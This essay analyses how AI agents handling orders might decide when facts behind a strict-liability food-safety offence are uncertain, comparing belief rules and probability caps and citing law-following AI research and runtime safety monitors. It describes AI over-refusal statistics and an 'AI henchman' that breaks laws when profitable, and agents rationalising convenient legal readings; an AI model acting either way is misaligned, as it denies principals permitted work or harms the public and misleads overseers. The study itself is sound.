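# AI agents and strict-liability offences: deciding by the probability of the prohibited facts

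## What strict liability changes for an agent that does not know the facts

A strict-liability offence is a crime with at least one element for which the prosecution does not have to prove knowledge, intent or carelessness. A shopkeeper can commit one by selling contaminated food that he honestly and reasonably believed was safe. Most serious crimes do require proof of fault. Theft, for example, requires dishonesty, so someone who takes another person's coat by mistake is not a thief. Legislatures use strict liability mostly to regulate things such as food, medicines, pollution and road traffic.

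A firm might well use an AI agent in these fields, meaning a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as ordering stock, paying suppliers or booking a truck. The agent works from records and messages and seldom sees the goods, so it will often be unsure of the fact that makes an act criminal. Its developer may have told it never to break the law. If it takes that to mean "do nothing you believe to be illegal", it will go ahead whenever the prohibited fact seems merely possible. Sometimes the fact will be true, so the agent can break the law repeatedly without ever believing that it is doing so.

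Such an agent could decide in at least four ways. It could refuse an act only if it believes the act is illegal (a belief rule). It could refuse whenever the probability of the prohibited fact exceeds a fixed limit (a probability cap). It could act if the benefit exceeds the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size (an expected-sanction rule). Or it could consider checking as a third option besides acting and refusing, and check whenever the information is worth the resources needed to get it (a check-first rule). Little published work compares these rules for strict-liability offences, and most of the relevant work comes from criminal law, economics, moral philosophy and machine learning. The rules mostly lead to the same decision when the facts are clear. Finding where they differ requires knowing what makes an act an offence and how likely an unsure agent is to commit one.

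### Elements and fault

Lawyers break an offence into elements, the facts that must be true for someone to have committed it. The standard American scheme comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to draw on. The Code's text, as given in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, defines an element as conduct, an attendant circumstance or a result of conduct. When someone ships adulterated food across a state line, the shipping is conduct and the food's adulteration is an attendant circumstance. The Code has no legal force of its own, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose fault provisions show its influence.

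The Code defines four levels of fault that an element of an offence can require. For a circumstance such as adulteration, a person acts purposely if he is aware of the circumstance, or believes or hopes that it exists. He acts knowingly if he is aware that it exists, and awareness of a "high probability" is enough unless he actually believes that it does not exist. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it exists, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk and his failure to notice it grossly departed from reasonable care.

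Under strict liability, which the Model Penal Code's drafters called absolute liability, the prosecutor has to prove only the fact in question, not the defendant's state of mind about it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) that legislatures use it to put the risk on those who at least have an opportunity to find out the facts, rather than on a helpless public. The Code's drafters were wary of it. For offences in other statutes, they accepted it only where the legislature's purpose to impose it was plain, and they reduced any conviction that rests on it to a "violation", a grade below crime.

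Under section 2.02(9) of the Code, knowledge that an act is illegal is not an element of an offence unless the Code or the definition of the offence makes it one. Even where the prosecutor must prove knowledge, this normally means knowledge of the facts. So if an agent asks itself whether it believes an act is illegal, the answer does not affect guilt for most offences, whatever level of fault they require.

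### How software can break a law written for people

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit their principals, the people or firms the agents work for. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal within the bounds of the law. It refuses illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The proposal does not require perfect obedience to every law, and its proponents are open to letting such an agent take some legal risk.

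The law addresses persons, and an AI agent is not one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law, as it currently stands, to telling cows to follow it. He describes two solutions. On the "actual" approach, the law imposes duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. On the "fictive" approach, an AI agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers the actual approach, mainly because AI agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, and a comparison with a human then gives no clear answer. Legislators have nonetheless used the fictive approach. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points to frontier-AI statutes in California and New York that both refer to conduct by models that would be murder,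 assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

The fictive test is unusually easy to apply to strict-liability offences. To decide whether an AI agent committed theft, one has to imagine a human with a matching state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues have to answer the objection that AI systems have no mental states to match. Shipping adulterated food avoids this difficulty because the offence depends on the state of the food, not on a state of mind. "The agent commits an offence" can therefore be shorthand for the agent doing something that would be an offence if a responsible human manager did it.

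As the law stands, the firm that deploys the agent bears the criminal risk, along with anyone in the firm who had a responsible share in the transaction. Strict liability does not by itself justify prosecuting the software. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) uses the analogy with strict liability to build a theoretical case for punishing AI systems, but rejects the idea because modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

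### A batch of sauce

Suppose a small sauce maker lets an AI agent handle its orders. A batch is ready for a customer in another state. The agent has read in a maintenance log that a faulty valve let cleaning fluid into some of that week's production, and on its evidence there is a 5% probability that this batch is adulterated. Shipping earns a profit of $400. If the firm ships the batch and it proves adulterated, the firm loses a total of $20,000 to the fine, the recall, legal costs and lost business. A laboratory test costs $30. These numbers are illustrative.

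The example uses a real law, Section 331(a) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, which prohibits introducing adulterated food into interstate commerce or causing its introduction. The provision contains no reference to a mental state. Under Section 333, the penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The actor's state of mind matters only for the higher maximum of three years and $10,000, which applies if the actor intended to defraud or mislead or has an earlier conviction.

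The same section has several good-faith exceptions, and two of them could protect an innocent shipper. Someone who received an article in interstate commerce and passed it on in good faith escapes the basic penalty, provided he gives officials the supplier's name and the papers when they ask. So does someone who received the article in good faith from a supplier in the United States and holds that supplier's signed guaranty that it is not adulterated. The sauce firm makes the batch itself and has no guaranty, so neither exception helps it. A firm that resells other people's sauce would be in a much better position, and an agent working for such a firm should find out whether a guaranty is on file before estimating the probability that the sauce is adulterated.

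*Dotterweich* shows how far the provision reaches. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, though it could not agree about the company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although, as Justice Murphy pointed out in dissent, nobody had claimed that he knew of the shipments. Murphy thought it wrong to impute guilt to such a man without a clear mandate from Congress. The majority declined to define which employees are closely enough involved in a shipment to share the guilt and left that to prosecutors, trial judges and juries. The case concerned drugs, but section 331(a) covers food in the same words.

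### From the probability of the fact to the probability of an offence

Let p be the factual probability, meaning the probability on the agent's evidence that the batch is adulterated, and let V be the probability that shipping it will be an offence. An offence requires both that the batch is adulterated and that the agent has any state of mind the law requires. The agent's state of mind is already settled when it ships, so V equals p if that state of mind meets the requirement and zero if it does not.

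Under strict liability there is nothing to meet, and V = p throughout.

Under a knowledge requirement, V = 0 while p is below the level that counts as a high probability, and V = p at or above it. The Code gives no number for that level. If a court set it at 80%, an agent that shipped at p = 79% would have no risk of committing the offence, but at p = 81% it would have an 81% risk.

Recklessness also has a threshold probability, but it varies with the circumstances. An agent that has recorded a 5% probability can hardly claim it was unaware of the risk, so the dispute will be over whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. A 5% chance of sending out food with cleaning fluid in it looks hard to justify when a $30 test would have settled the question. The same risk might be justifiable if no test existed and the customer was a relief kitchen with nothing else to serve.

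Under negligence, whether the agent was at fault depends on the probability it should have assigned to the prohibited facts. Suppose it never opened the maintenance log and estimates that probability at 0.1%, when a careful reader of the log would have estimated 5%. The agent thinks it runs almost no risk of committing an offence, but on the evidence it should have gathered the chance is 5%, if a court would regard a 5% risk as substantial and unjustifiable and the oversight as gross.

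Purpose is the simplest case. An agent that ships the batch to gain $400 neither believes nor hopes that the batch is bad, and V stays at zero until the evidence is strong enough for the agent to believe the batch is bad.

| Fault required as to adulteration | V at p = 5% | V at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0 | 95% |
| Knowledge | 0 | 95% |
| Recklessness | 0 or 5%, depending on whether the risk was justifiable | 95% |
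| Negligence | 0 or 5%, on the same question and on what the agent should have noticed | 95% |
| None (strict liability) | 5% | 95% |

The right-hand column assumes that 95% counts both as a high probability and as belief, and that nothing justified the shipment. There the fault requirement makes no difference at all. In the middle column it makes all the difference. Fault requirements protect an actor who is in doubt, and strict liability takes that protection away. An agent that ships at 5% under a knowledge requirement is in the clear however the batch turns out; under strict liability about one such shipment in twenty is a crime, if its probabilities are sound. (V is the probability of an offence. The probability that anyone detects and punishes the offence is lower, sometimes much lower.)

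Strict liability also gives the agent more reason to find out the facts. Under a knowledge requirement, an agent that cared only about avoiding offences could ship at a 5% probability of the prohibited facts and leave the log unread, since V is already zero and no information can lower it. The clause about high probability limits this convenient ignorance only when the probability is high. Under strict liability, V stays at 5% if the agent remains ignorant, but a reliable test that comes back clean brings it close to zero.

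### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the law

So far the agent has known what the law prohibits, but often it will not. The U.S. Code's *Adulterated food* section has examples of both doubt about the facts and doubt about the law. Confectionery generally counts as adulterated if it contains more than half a per cent of alcohol by volume, which a laboratory can measure. It also counts as adulterated if it has a non-nutritive object embedded in it, unless the responsible Secretary judges, as provided by regulations, that the object has practical functional value and does not make the product hazardous. An agent can know everything about the stick in a lollipop or the toy in a chocolate egg and still be unsure whether this exception covers it.

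Write q for the probability that the law covers the case, meaning that it prohibits the act if the suspected fact obtains. Under strict liability an offence then needs both things to be true, and if the two are independent,

V = q × p.

With q = 80% and p = 5%, V is 4%. V is also 4% for an agent that is certain of the facts but gives only a 4% probability to the reading of the law that would make its act an offence. A laboratory test will help the first agent but not the second, which needs a lawyer or a ruling from the regulator.

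Independence can fail. A warning letter from the regulator about a particular thickener may raise both the probability that the rule covers thickeners and the probability that this batch contains too much of one. In other cases the reading of the law determines which fact matters. Suppose a limit on some contaminant might apply to a sauce as sold or to the sauce as eaten, after dilution. The agent gives the first reading 80% and the second 20%. The batch has a 30% chance of exceeding the limit as sold and a 2% chance as eaten. No single p exists here, and the agent has to add up over the readings:

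V = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244, or about 24%.

V cannot exceed p when there is only one suspected fact, whatever the dependence, because there is no offence without that fact. An agent that ignores legal uncertainty and uses p alone therefore errs towards caution. In the sauce example q is 1, so V equals p.

Under section 2.04 in Open Casebook's text of the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. A mistake about the law is usually no defence, except for someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. Under strict liability, a mistake of fact excuses nothing, because there is no required state of mind for it to rule out, but on the face of the Code the exception for official statements remains. An agent with a written interpretation from the regulator may therefore be safer than an agent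 with an honest but wrong belief about what is in the jar.

### Elements an agent can change and elements it can only find out

An agent that can revise its plan has a different degree of control over each type of element. Conduct is the easiest to control, because the agent decides it. If the batch stays in the warehouse, nobody has introduced it into interstate commerce, so V under section 331(a) is zero whatever the batch contains.

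A circumstance is already fixed when the agent decides. When the agent arranges shipping, the sauce either contains cleaning fluid or it doesn't, and the agent can't change that however carefully it chooses a carrier or route. The agent's p describes its evidence about the sauce. It can learn more, pick a different batch with a better history, or hold the goods back.

When the prohibited fact is a result of the agent's act, p depends on the plan itself. For example, Section 331(k) of the U.S. Code prohibits any act that results in food becoming adulterated while it is held for sale after interstate shipment. Suppose the sauce firm also resells bottled fruit from another state, and its agent chooses where to store it. A cheap shed with mice might carry an 8% chance of contamination, and a clean cold store 1%. The agent can lower V from 8% to 1% by choosing the cold store, without learning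 anything new. An agent that asks only whether it may carry out a given plan would miss this option.

*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned a charge under section 331(k) against the president of Acme Markets, a national food chain, over the condition of a warehouse. The U.S. Supreme Court read the statute as imposing a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, a duty to put measures in place to prevent them. For an agent that controls storage, cleaning schedules and stock rotation, that duty affects how it plans from the start, well before any particular pallet is ready to ship.

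The formula also needs a correction for results. Under the Code, a person causes a result knowingly only if he is aware that it is practically certain, a stricter test than the high probability that suffices for a circumstance. Where liability is absolute, section 2.03(4) requires the result to have been a probable consequence of the conduct, but the drafters did not say how probable. If a freak chain of events contaminates fruit in a well-run cold store, there may be no offence even though the prohibited result has occurred. So p is an upper limit on V for result elements, while V equals p for circumstances such as the state of the sauce.

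## Refusing only what the agent believes to be illegal

An agent that refuses only what it believes to be illegal obeys the law roughly as people do. People avoid what they recognise as illegal, and they are considered law-abiding even though they don't estimate the odds of an offence each time they post a parcel or accept a banknote.

The rule also keeps the agent from being what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman". They observe that people comply with the law partly because breaking it has bad consequences and partly because they respect it. An AI henchman has only the first motive. It obeys or breaks the law depending on which serves its principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. An agent with a belief rule refuses any act it believes to be illegal, however large the profit and however small the chance that anyone finds out.

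The agent also doesn't stop work over remote possibilities. Almost any act would be an offence on some unlikely set of facts: the parcel might contain drugs, or the invoice might be part of a fraud. AI models already refuse too much. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which refused 85% to 99% of the requests it should have refused but complied with only 71% to 85% of those it should have accepted. These figures cover requests for content, not actions such as shipping goods. Overcautious agents could even lead to more lawbreaking, because every legal constraint burdens the principal and some customers would instead buy an agent willing to break the law.

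Refusing only what the agent believes to be illegal can also prevent discrimination. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, and therefore refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. Suppose that 3% of men and 1% of women who make some request have a violent purpose. An agent that refuses when the probability of a violent purpose is above 2% would turn away every man and no woman, while one that refuses only above 50% would treat them all alike.

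The belief rule works very well for offences that require knowledge of the prohibited fact. If courts put the "high probability" that counts as knowledge at 80%, an agent that refuses at anything above 50% stops long before it could commit the offence. The rule works less well when recklessness is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a deceptive business practice under the Model Penal Code, which covers false written statements that someone makes to obtain property while knowing they are false or being reckless about whether they are. An agent that sees a 40% chance that its sales claim is false does not believe the claim is false, but a court might well call it reckless.

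### A 40% risk and no belief

Suppose a second entry in the sauce maker's maintenance log raises the probability that the batch is adulterated from 5% to 40%. An agent that counts only probabilities above 50% as belief does not believe that the batch is adulterated, so it does not believe that shipping is illegal, and it ships. If it ships a hundred such batches, about forty of the shipments will be crimes. The agent can predict this, even though it could honestly say of any one shipment that it was probably legal.

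The rule is also bad for the firm, which loses an average of $8,000 per batch (40% of $20,000) for a $400 profit. A $30 test would have prevented nearly all of that loss, but the agent has no reason to order one because the rule already allows it to ship.

Ordinary usage makes this worse, because people often need to be rather more than 51% sure before they say they believe something. An agent that set its threshold for belief at 80% would ship even when the probability of the prohibited facts was 79%.

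Doubt about the law can widen the gap further. Suppose the agent thinks it 70% likely that a batch contains more of some additive than a certain limit allows, and 70% likely that the limit applies to sauces. If the two are independent, the probability of an offence is

V = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The agent believes that the batch is over the limit and that the limit applies. But it ships the batch because it does not believe that shipping is illegal.

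Knowing more law would make such an agent refuse only where some law forbids running the risk. A defender of the belief rule might say that the agent doesn't know enough law. If it knew of the duty, set out in *Park*, to seek out violations, it might conclude that shipping untested sauce at a 40% risk is itself illegal, and the belief rule would stop it. But section 331(a) doesn't forbid running that risk, because someone who ships a sound batch does not commit the offence, however little he knew about the batch.

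### Doubt about the law in the law-following proposal

O'Keefe and colleagues were mostly writing about doubt over what the law requires, rather than about the facts, so it would be unfair to treat this failure as a refutation of law-following AI. Their 2025 article ends with ten research questions, and the fourth is how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to violate the law. There they write that a law-following agent refrains from actions that it "believes would violate" a law it has to follow, but they immediately add that it is not always clear what the law requires. The rest of the discussion is about that difficulty.

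They consider two ways for the agent to resolve legal uncertainty. It could rely on its own reading of the legal materials, but this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and an agent ready to act on those could threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it could predict how a court would decide, which ties its judgement to a human authority. Prediction is less useful for the many rules binding the executive branch that are unlikely ever to come before a court. The agent also must not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these bears on whether the act is legal. American federal courts face a similar task when they must predict how a state's highest court would rule on an unsettled point of state law, and they could not properly base that prediction on how easily a judge could be bribed.

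Predicting how a court would rule adds little in the sauce maker's case. The law is clear, so the agent predicts that a court with all the evidence would convict if the batch was adulterated and acquit if it was not, which leaves the agent with the same 40% estimate it started with. But the ban on counting hidden evidence also applies to factual doubt. An agent should not lower its estimate because nobody is likely to open the jar and test it, since that doesn't affect whether the shipment is legal either.

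The seventh research question is how rigorously an agent should follow the law, and when it should be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should probably be able to do so sometimes, at least for some laws. Their reasons are that it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to a given set of facts, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Again, they treat the law as uncertain and the facts as given.

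In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues likewise conclude that agents should probably obey many laws less than perfectly. They draw on research about perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. They also cite work on replacing selective enforcement of the European Union's data protection law with comprehensive automated monitoring, which could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended.

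This argument has some force for strict liability. A legislature that creates a strict-liability offence may be relying on prosecutors not to charge people who were merely unlucky, and an agent that never took any factual risk would then be stricter than the legislature wanted. That might justify shipping when the probability of the prohibited facts is 0.1%, but it hardly justifies shipping when the probability is 40% and a test is cheap.

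The proceedings come closest to addressing factual doubt in a discussion of autonomous weapons. A weapon that is too permissive in choosing targets harms civilians, while one that is too cautious may endanger the soldiers who depend on it by refusing to engage a lawful target. Whether a figure on a screen is carrying a rifle or a spade is a question of fact, but O'Keefe and colleagues stress how hard it is to define legal concepts such as "military advantage" or when a civilian counts as a direct participant in hostilities.

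Other parts of the 2025 article suggest a stricter standard than belief. O'Keefe and colleagues write that an agent must be able to tell whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law". A 40% risk is surely undue if a $30 test could remove it, even though the agent believes that the shipment is legal. They are also open to letting an agent take some legal risk. An agent that refused only what it believed to be illegal wouldn't need that permission, so they seem to assume that an agent would normally refuse some acts that are merely risky. However, the phrase "undue risk" comes from a passage about legal reasoning, and the alternative they discuss there is to ask human lawyers, who can't resolve a factual doubt about what is in the sauce.

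Their discussion of mental states also leaves the matter open. They argue that an agent would be law-following with respect to deceptive business practices if it never made false or misleading statements to obtain property, and that policymakers should care more about whether agents make harmful false statements than about whether they are culpable. By that standard, an agent that ships adulterated sauce has failed, whatever it believed. But they also suggest a test under which an agent commits a crime if it does the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harmful consequence. If the probability of adulteration is 40%, a reasonable person might fear that the sauce was bad without quite expecting it, so an agent following the belief rule could ship adulterated sauce and still pass this second test.

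The evidence that agents could follow the law mostly concerns legal skill. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to particular facts correctly 82.2% of the time, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher on the benchmark than GPT-3.5. In these tests, the model applies a rule to facts it is given, whereas the sauce maker's agent knows the rule and has to estimate the facts.

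### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and some of these have rules on illegality. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, requires models to comply with applicable laws and adds that they "must not engage in illegal activity". In 2023 Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude, a list of principles used in training. One favours the response "least associated with" planning or engaging in illegal activity, among other things.

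The two sentences differ when the facts are in doubt, because the Model Spec's rule does not mention what the model believes. Read literally, it works like a strict-liability offence, so a model that ships adulterated sauce has broken it no matter how sound the sauce seemed. But a model doesn't know which batches are adulterated, so it can't apply the rule directly and needs another rule for what to do when it is unsure.

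Anthropic's principle compares possible responses. Holding the sauce back is always less closely associated with illegal activity than shipping it, whether the probability of adulteration is 40% or 0.4%. An agent that followed only this principle would refuse to ship the sauce over even the remotest possibility of adulteration. Anthropic used the principle alongside others, so the trained model need not behave this way. Neither sentence includes a probability or distinguishes doubt about the facts from doubt about the law.

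Both companies have revised their documents since. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) report that a later Model Spec, also from 2025, still requires compliance with applicable laws and ranks its rules in a "chain of command". They also report that Anthropic's revised constitution of 2026 no longer incorporates legal texts in the way the original did, when it drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that it tries to give better guidance on conflicts between values. These changes help a model that faces two competing instructions. But the sauce maker's agent can be sure that the law outranks its employer's profit and still not know how probable adulteration must be before it should refuse.

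Published rules are also weak evidence of what models do. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well deployed systems follow applicable laws or reason about their legal obligations. Kolt and colleagues propose testing whether systems check that an act is legal before doing it and can identify the legally relevant facts. Such tests would show whether an agent notices the entry about the faulty valve. To learn whether it ships when the probability of the prohibited facts is 40%, testers would also have to vary the strength of the evidence and record where the agent starts to refuse.

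In their survey, Kolt and colleagues say that designers must choose a level of assurance for legal compliance, with probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees among the options. For the sauce maker, a probabilistic specification might be that no more than one shipment in a thousand is adulterated. An agent that follows the belief rule with a 50% threshold can't be relied on to meet that, because its failure rate depends on how many doubtful batches arrive. A formal guarantee is no easier, because a mathematical proof about the software might establish that the agent never ships a batch it believes to be adulterated, but not that it never ships an adulterated one.

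### Lowering the threshold

A defender of the belief rule has a good reply, which is to give up the 50% threshold. Belief can be treated as a probability above some level, and that level doesn't have to be 50%. If the agent counts as believing that an act is illegal whenever the probability of an offence is above 3%, it refuses to ship the sauce both at 40% and at the original 5%.

This repair works, but it turns the belief rule into something else. With a threshold t, the agent refuses whenever V is greater than t. Under strict liability, where one fact and one reading of the law are in doubt and the two are independent, that means whenever

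q × p > t.

If the law is clear, q is 1, and the agent refuses whenever p is greater than t, which is a probability cap. In these cases, anyone who defends the belief rule in this way disagrees with a defender of the cap only about what to call the rule.

The name does have practical consequences. A person who thinks there is a 3% chance of rain does not believe that it will rain. If a developer tells a language model to refuse what it believes to be illegal, the model will probably take "believes" in its ordinary sense and ship even when the probability of the prohibited facts is 40%. The developer therefore has to write the threshold into the instruction. Alternatively, the developer could tell the agent to refuse whatever it believes carries an undue risk of illegality, which is close to the other phrase in the 2025 article. To specify which risks are undue, the developer then has to give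 the agent either a number or a way of weighing the risk against something else.

A number is also easier to check than a belief. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to establish what an AI agent knew or intended, such as looking at the information it received, reading its written reasoning or examining its internal workings. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants were evenly split on whether a human mental state is something the subject actually experiences or whatever best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some form of the second view.

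If that view is right and an agent's beliefs are whatever best explains its behaviour, the fact that it shipped the sauce is some evidence that it did not believe shipping was illegal. An auditor would therefore find it hard to show that the agent had ever broken a rule against doing what it believes to be illegal. If the agent has to record a probability before it acts, the auditor can compare 40% with the threshold without needing a theory of belief, although the recorded figure may be wrong.

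### One threshold or two

The repaired rule still needs to specify how to treat uncertainty about the law. Consider two agents that both put the probability of an offence at 4%. The first is certain of the law but thinks there is a 4% chance that its sauce contains cleaning fluid. The second is selling a chocolate egg with a toy inside and is certain of the facts, but thinks there is a 4% chance that the law prohibits the egg. Under a single threshold, both agents refuse if it is 3% and go ahead if it is 5%.

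The two kinds of doubt need different remedies, a laboratory test for the sauce and a legal opinion for the egg, which is a reason to treat them separately. Treating them alike still has some appeal, because an offence is no less an offence whichever kind of doubt preceded it, and a single number is simple to state and audit.

The two risks also differ when the agent repeats the act. If the first agent ships a thousand batches whose contamination is independent, about forty shipments will be offences, and almost certainly at least one will be. If the second sells a thousand identical eggs, the average is also forty, but there is a 96% chance that no sale is an offence and a 4% chance that all of them are. One legal opinion could settle the question for all thousand eggs, whereas the sauce maker may need a thousand tests. If the opinion costs, say, $600, that is 60 cents per egg, compared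 with $30 to test each batch of sauce. A firm that sells the same product many times therefore has little excuse for leaving a legal doubt unresolved, which favours a lower threshold for doubt about the law.

Other considerations favour a higher threshold. If legal systems need some disobedience in order to develop, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, somebody has to act on contested readings of the law so that courts can rule on them. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry about AI systems that never contest an entrenched interpretation. Selling the egg openly might lead to a ruling that helps every other seller, whereas selling a jar of sauce with cleaning fluid in it would not clarify the law.

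However, an agent can persuade itself of a convenient reading of a statute more easily than of a convenient laboratory result. O'Keefe and colleagues want some way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or rationalising. An agent with a more generous threshold for legal doubt than for factual doubt would also have a reason to describe its factual doubts as legal ones.

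These arguments don't yield a particular pair of numbers, and for a small firm a single limit on V may be enough to decide when to refuse. The agent should still estimate p and q separately and report both, because a manager who is told only that there is a 4% chance of an offence can't tell whether to call the laboratory or the lawyer.

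## Refusing above a fixed probability of the prohibited fact

Under a probability cap, the agent first rules out every action that carries too high a probability of the prohibited fact, and then takes the most useful action that remains. Write U(a) for the usefulness of an action a to the principal, p(a) for the factual probability if the agent takes it, and t for the limit. The agent then has to

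maximise U(a), subject to p(a) ≤ t.

The agent ignores usefulness in the first step, so an action that the limit excludes stays excluded however profitable it is. Doing nothing normally has zero probability of involving the prohibited fact, so the agent normally has at least one action left.

Suppose the sauce maker could fill its order from any of three batches. The doubtful batch has a 5% chance of being adulterated. An older batch has a 1% chance, but sells for less because it is closer to its expiry date. A batch from a second kitchen has a 0.05% chance and costs more to transport.

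| Action | Profit | p | Within 2%? | Within 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship the doubtful batch | $400 | 5% | No | No |
| Ship the older batch | $340 | 1% | Yes | No |
| Ship from the second kitchen | $220 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Ship nothing | $0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

With a 2% cap the agent ships the older batch, and with a 0.1% cap it ships from the second kitchen. Under either cap, it would refuse to ship the doubtful batch even if the customer offered $40,000. If the firm had only the doubtful batch, the agent would ship nothing and forgo the $400.

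Shipping the older batch under the 2% cap is a poor choice for the firm. It earns $120 more than shipping from the second kitchen, but its expected loss is $200 (1% of $20,000) rather than $10. An agent that counts only profit as usefulness ignores every risk below the cap. The developer can correct this by subtracting the expected loss from U, so that the agent ships from the second kitchen under both caps.

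The cap suits strict-liability offences better than offences that require knowledge. If an offence requires knowledge, shipping with a 5% probability of the prohibited fact could not be an offence, but an agent with a 2% cap would still refuse to ship.

### Chance constraints and expected costs

Engineers call a requirement of this form a chance constraint. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in 1959 for planning problems in which nobody can be sure that a plan will meet its requirements. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) has a typical example, for a car that must avoid other vehicles:

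P(C(x, δ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is the state of the car, δ is the uncertain position of another vehicle, C ≤ 0 means that the two don't collide, and ε is the probability of failure that the designer tolerates. If C ≤ 0 instead means that the sauce is sound, ε is the agent's limit t.

Safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error under some safety requirement, more commonly limits the expected cost. For a single shipment with a fixed loss, this is equivalent to capping the probability: if an adulterated batch costs the firm $20,000, a $400 limit on the expected loss is a 2% cap. The two approaches differ when losses vary. If the firm would lose only $1,000 on an adulterated batch sent to a small shop, the $400 limit lets the agent run a 40% risk of committing the same offence.

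A limit on the average loss can also allow frequent unacceptable losses, as Entesari and Fazlyab prove in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026). In their example, the loss is slightly above an unacceptable level τ with probability α and is otherwise zero. The average loss is then only slightly above α × τ, so any limit on the average higher than α × τ can permit an unacceptable loss with probability α. In the sauce maker's case, a $1,100 limit on the expected loss would permit a 5% chance of losing $20,000. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits expected cost, so an agent that satisfies its limit on average may exceed it on a particular run.

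A designer can guarantee a probability limit by setting a strict enough limit on expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for humanoid and flying robots. In a run of T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step. If the expected total cost is no more than zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ.

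Limiting the probability of any offence does not guarantee that the expected number of offences stays within the same limit. Suppose ten batches came from one vat, and there is a 1% chance that the vat was contaminated. The probability of any offence is 1%, but the expected number of offences is 0.1, because all ten batches would be contaminated. A 2% cap on the probability of any offence allows the agent to ship them, while a limit of 0.02 on the expected number of offences does not.

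### Agents and vehicles with a limit on risk

Designers of automated vehicles already treat some laws as constraints. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, planning software can enforce a rule directly if the rule can be written as an inequality, such as a speed limit or a minimum following distance. If a car may break a rule in some circumstances, the software can instead penalise routes that break it.

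A direct limit works well for the car's own speed, which the car controls, but is harder to apply to what other drivers do. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) explains that a car which guards against every move another driver could make may become excessively cautious, and uses a chance constraint so that the car can discount very unlikely moves. The paper is about avoiding collisions rather than offences, but an agent that refused to ship sauce at any probability of the prohibited fact above zero would also be too cautious.

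*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) puts a limit of this kind on AI agents while they work. Its monitor describes each situation by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It uses records of earlier runs to estimate how often one situation leads to another. In one household example, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a level the user has chosen.

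In the household tests, asking the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by about 65%, and the agent still completed about 80% of the tasks it completed without a monitor. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by about 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was asked to reconsider. In simulated driving, the monitor predicted collisions and breaches of traffic law up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds.

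ProbGuard predicts what will happen next, whereas the sauce maker's agent is unsure about what is already in the jar. A closer parallel is a monitor that decides whether an agent may share a file that might contain personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) considers a simple cut-off on the probability that the file contains such data, and rejects it as a "fragile trade-off between security and utility". Its alternative also uses a cut-off, but applies it to an upper bound on the probability that the agent's whole course of action ends in an unsafe state.

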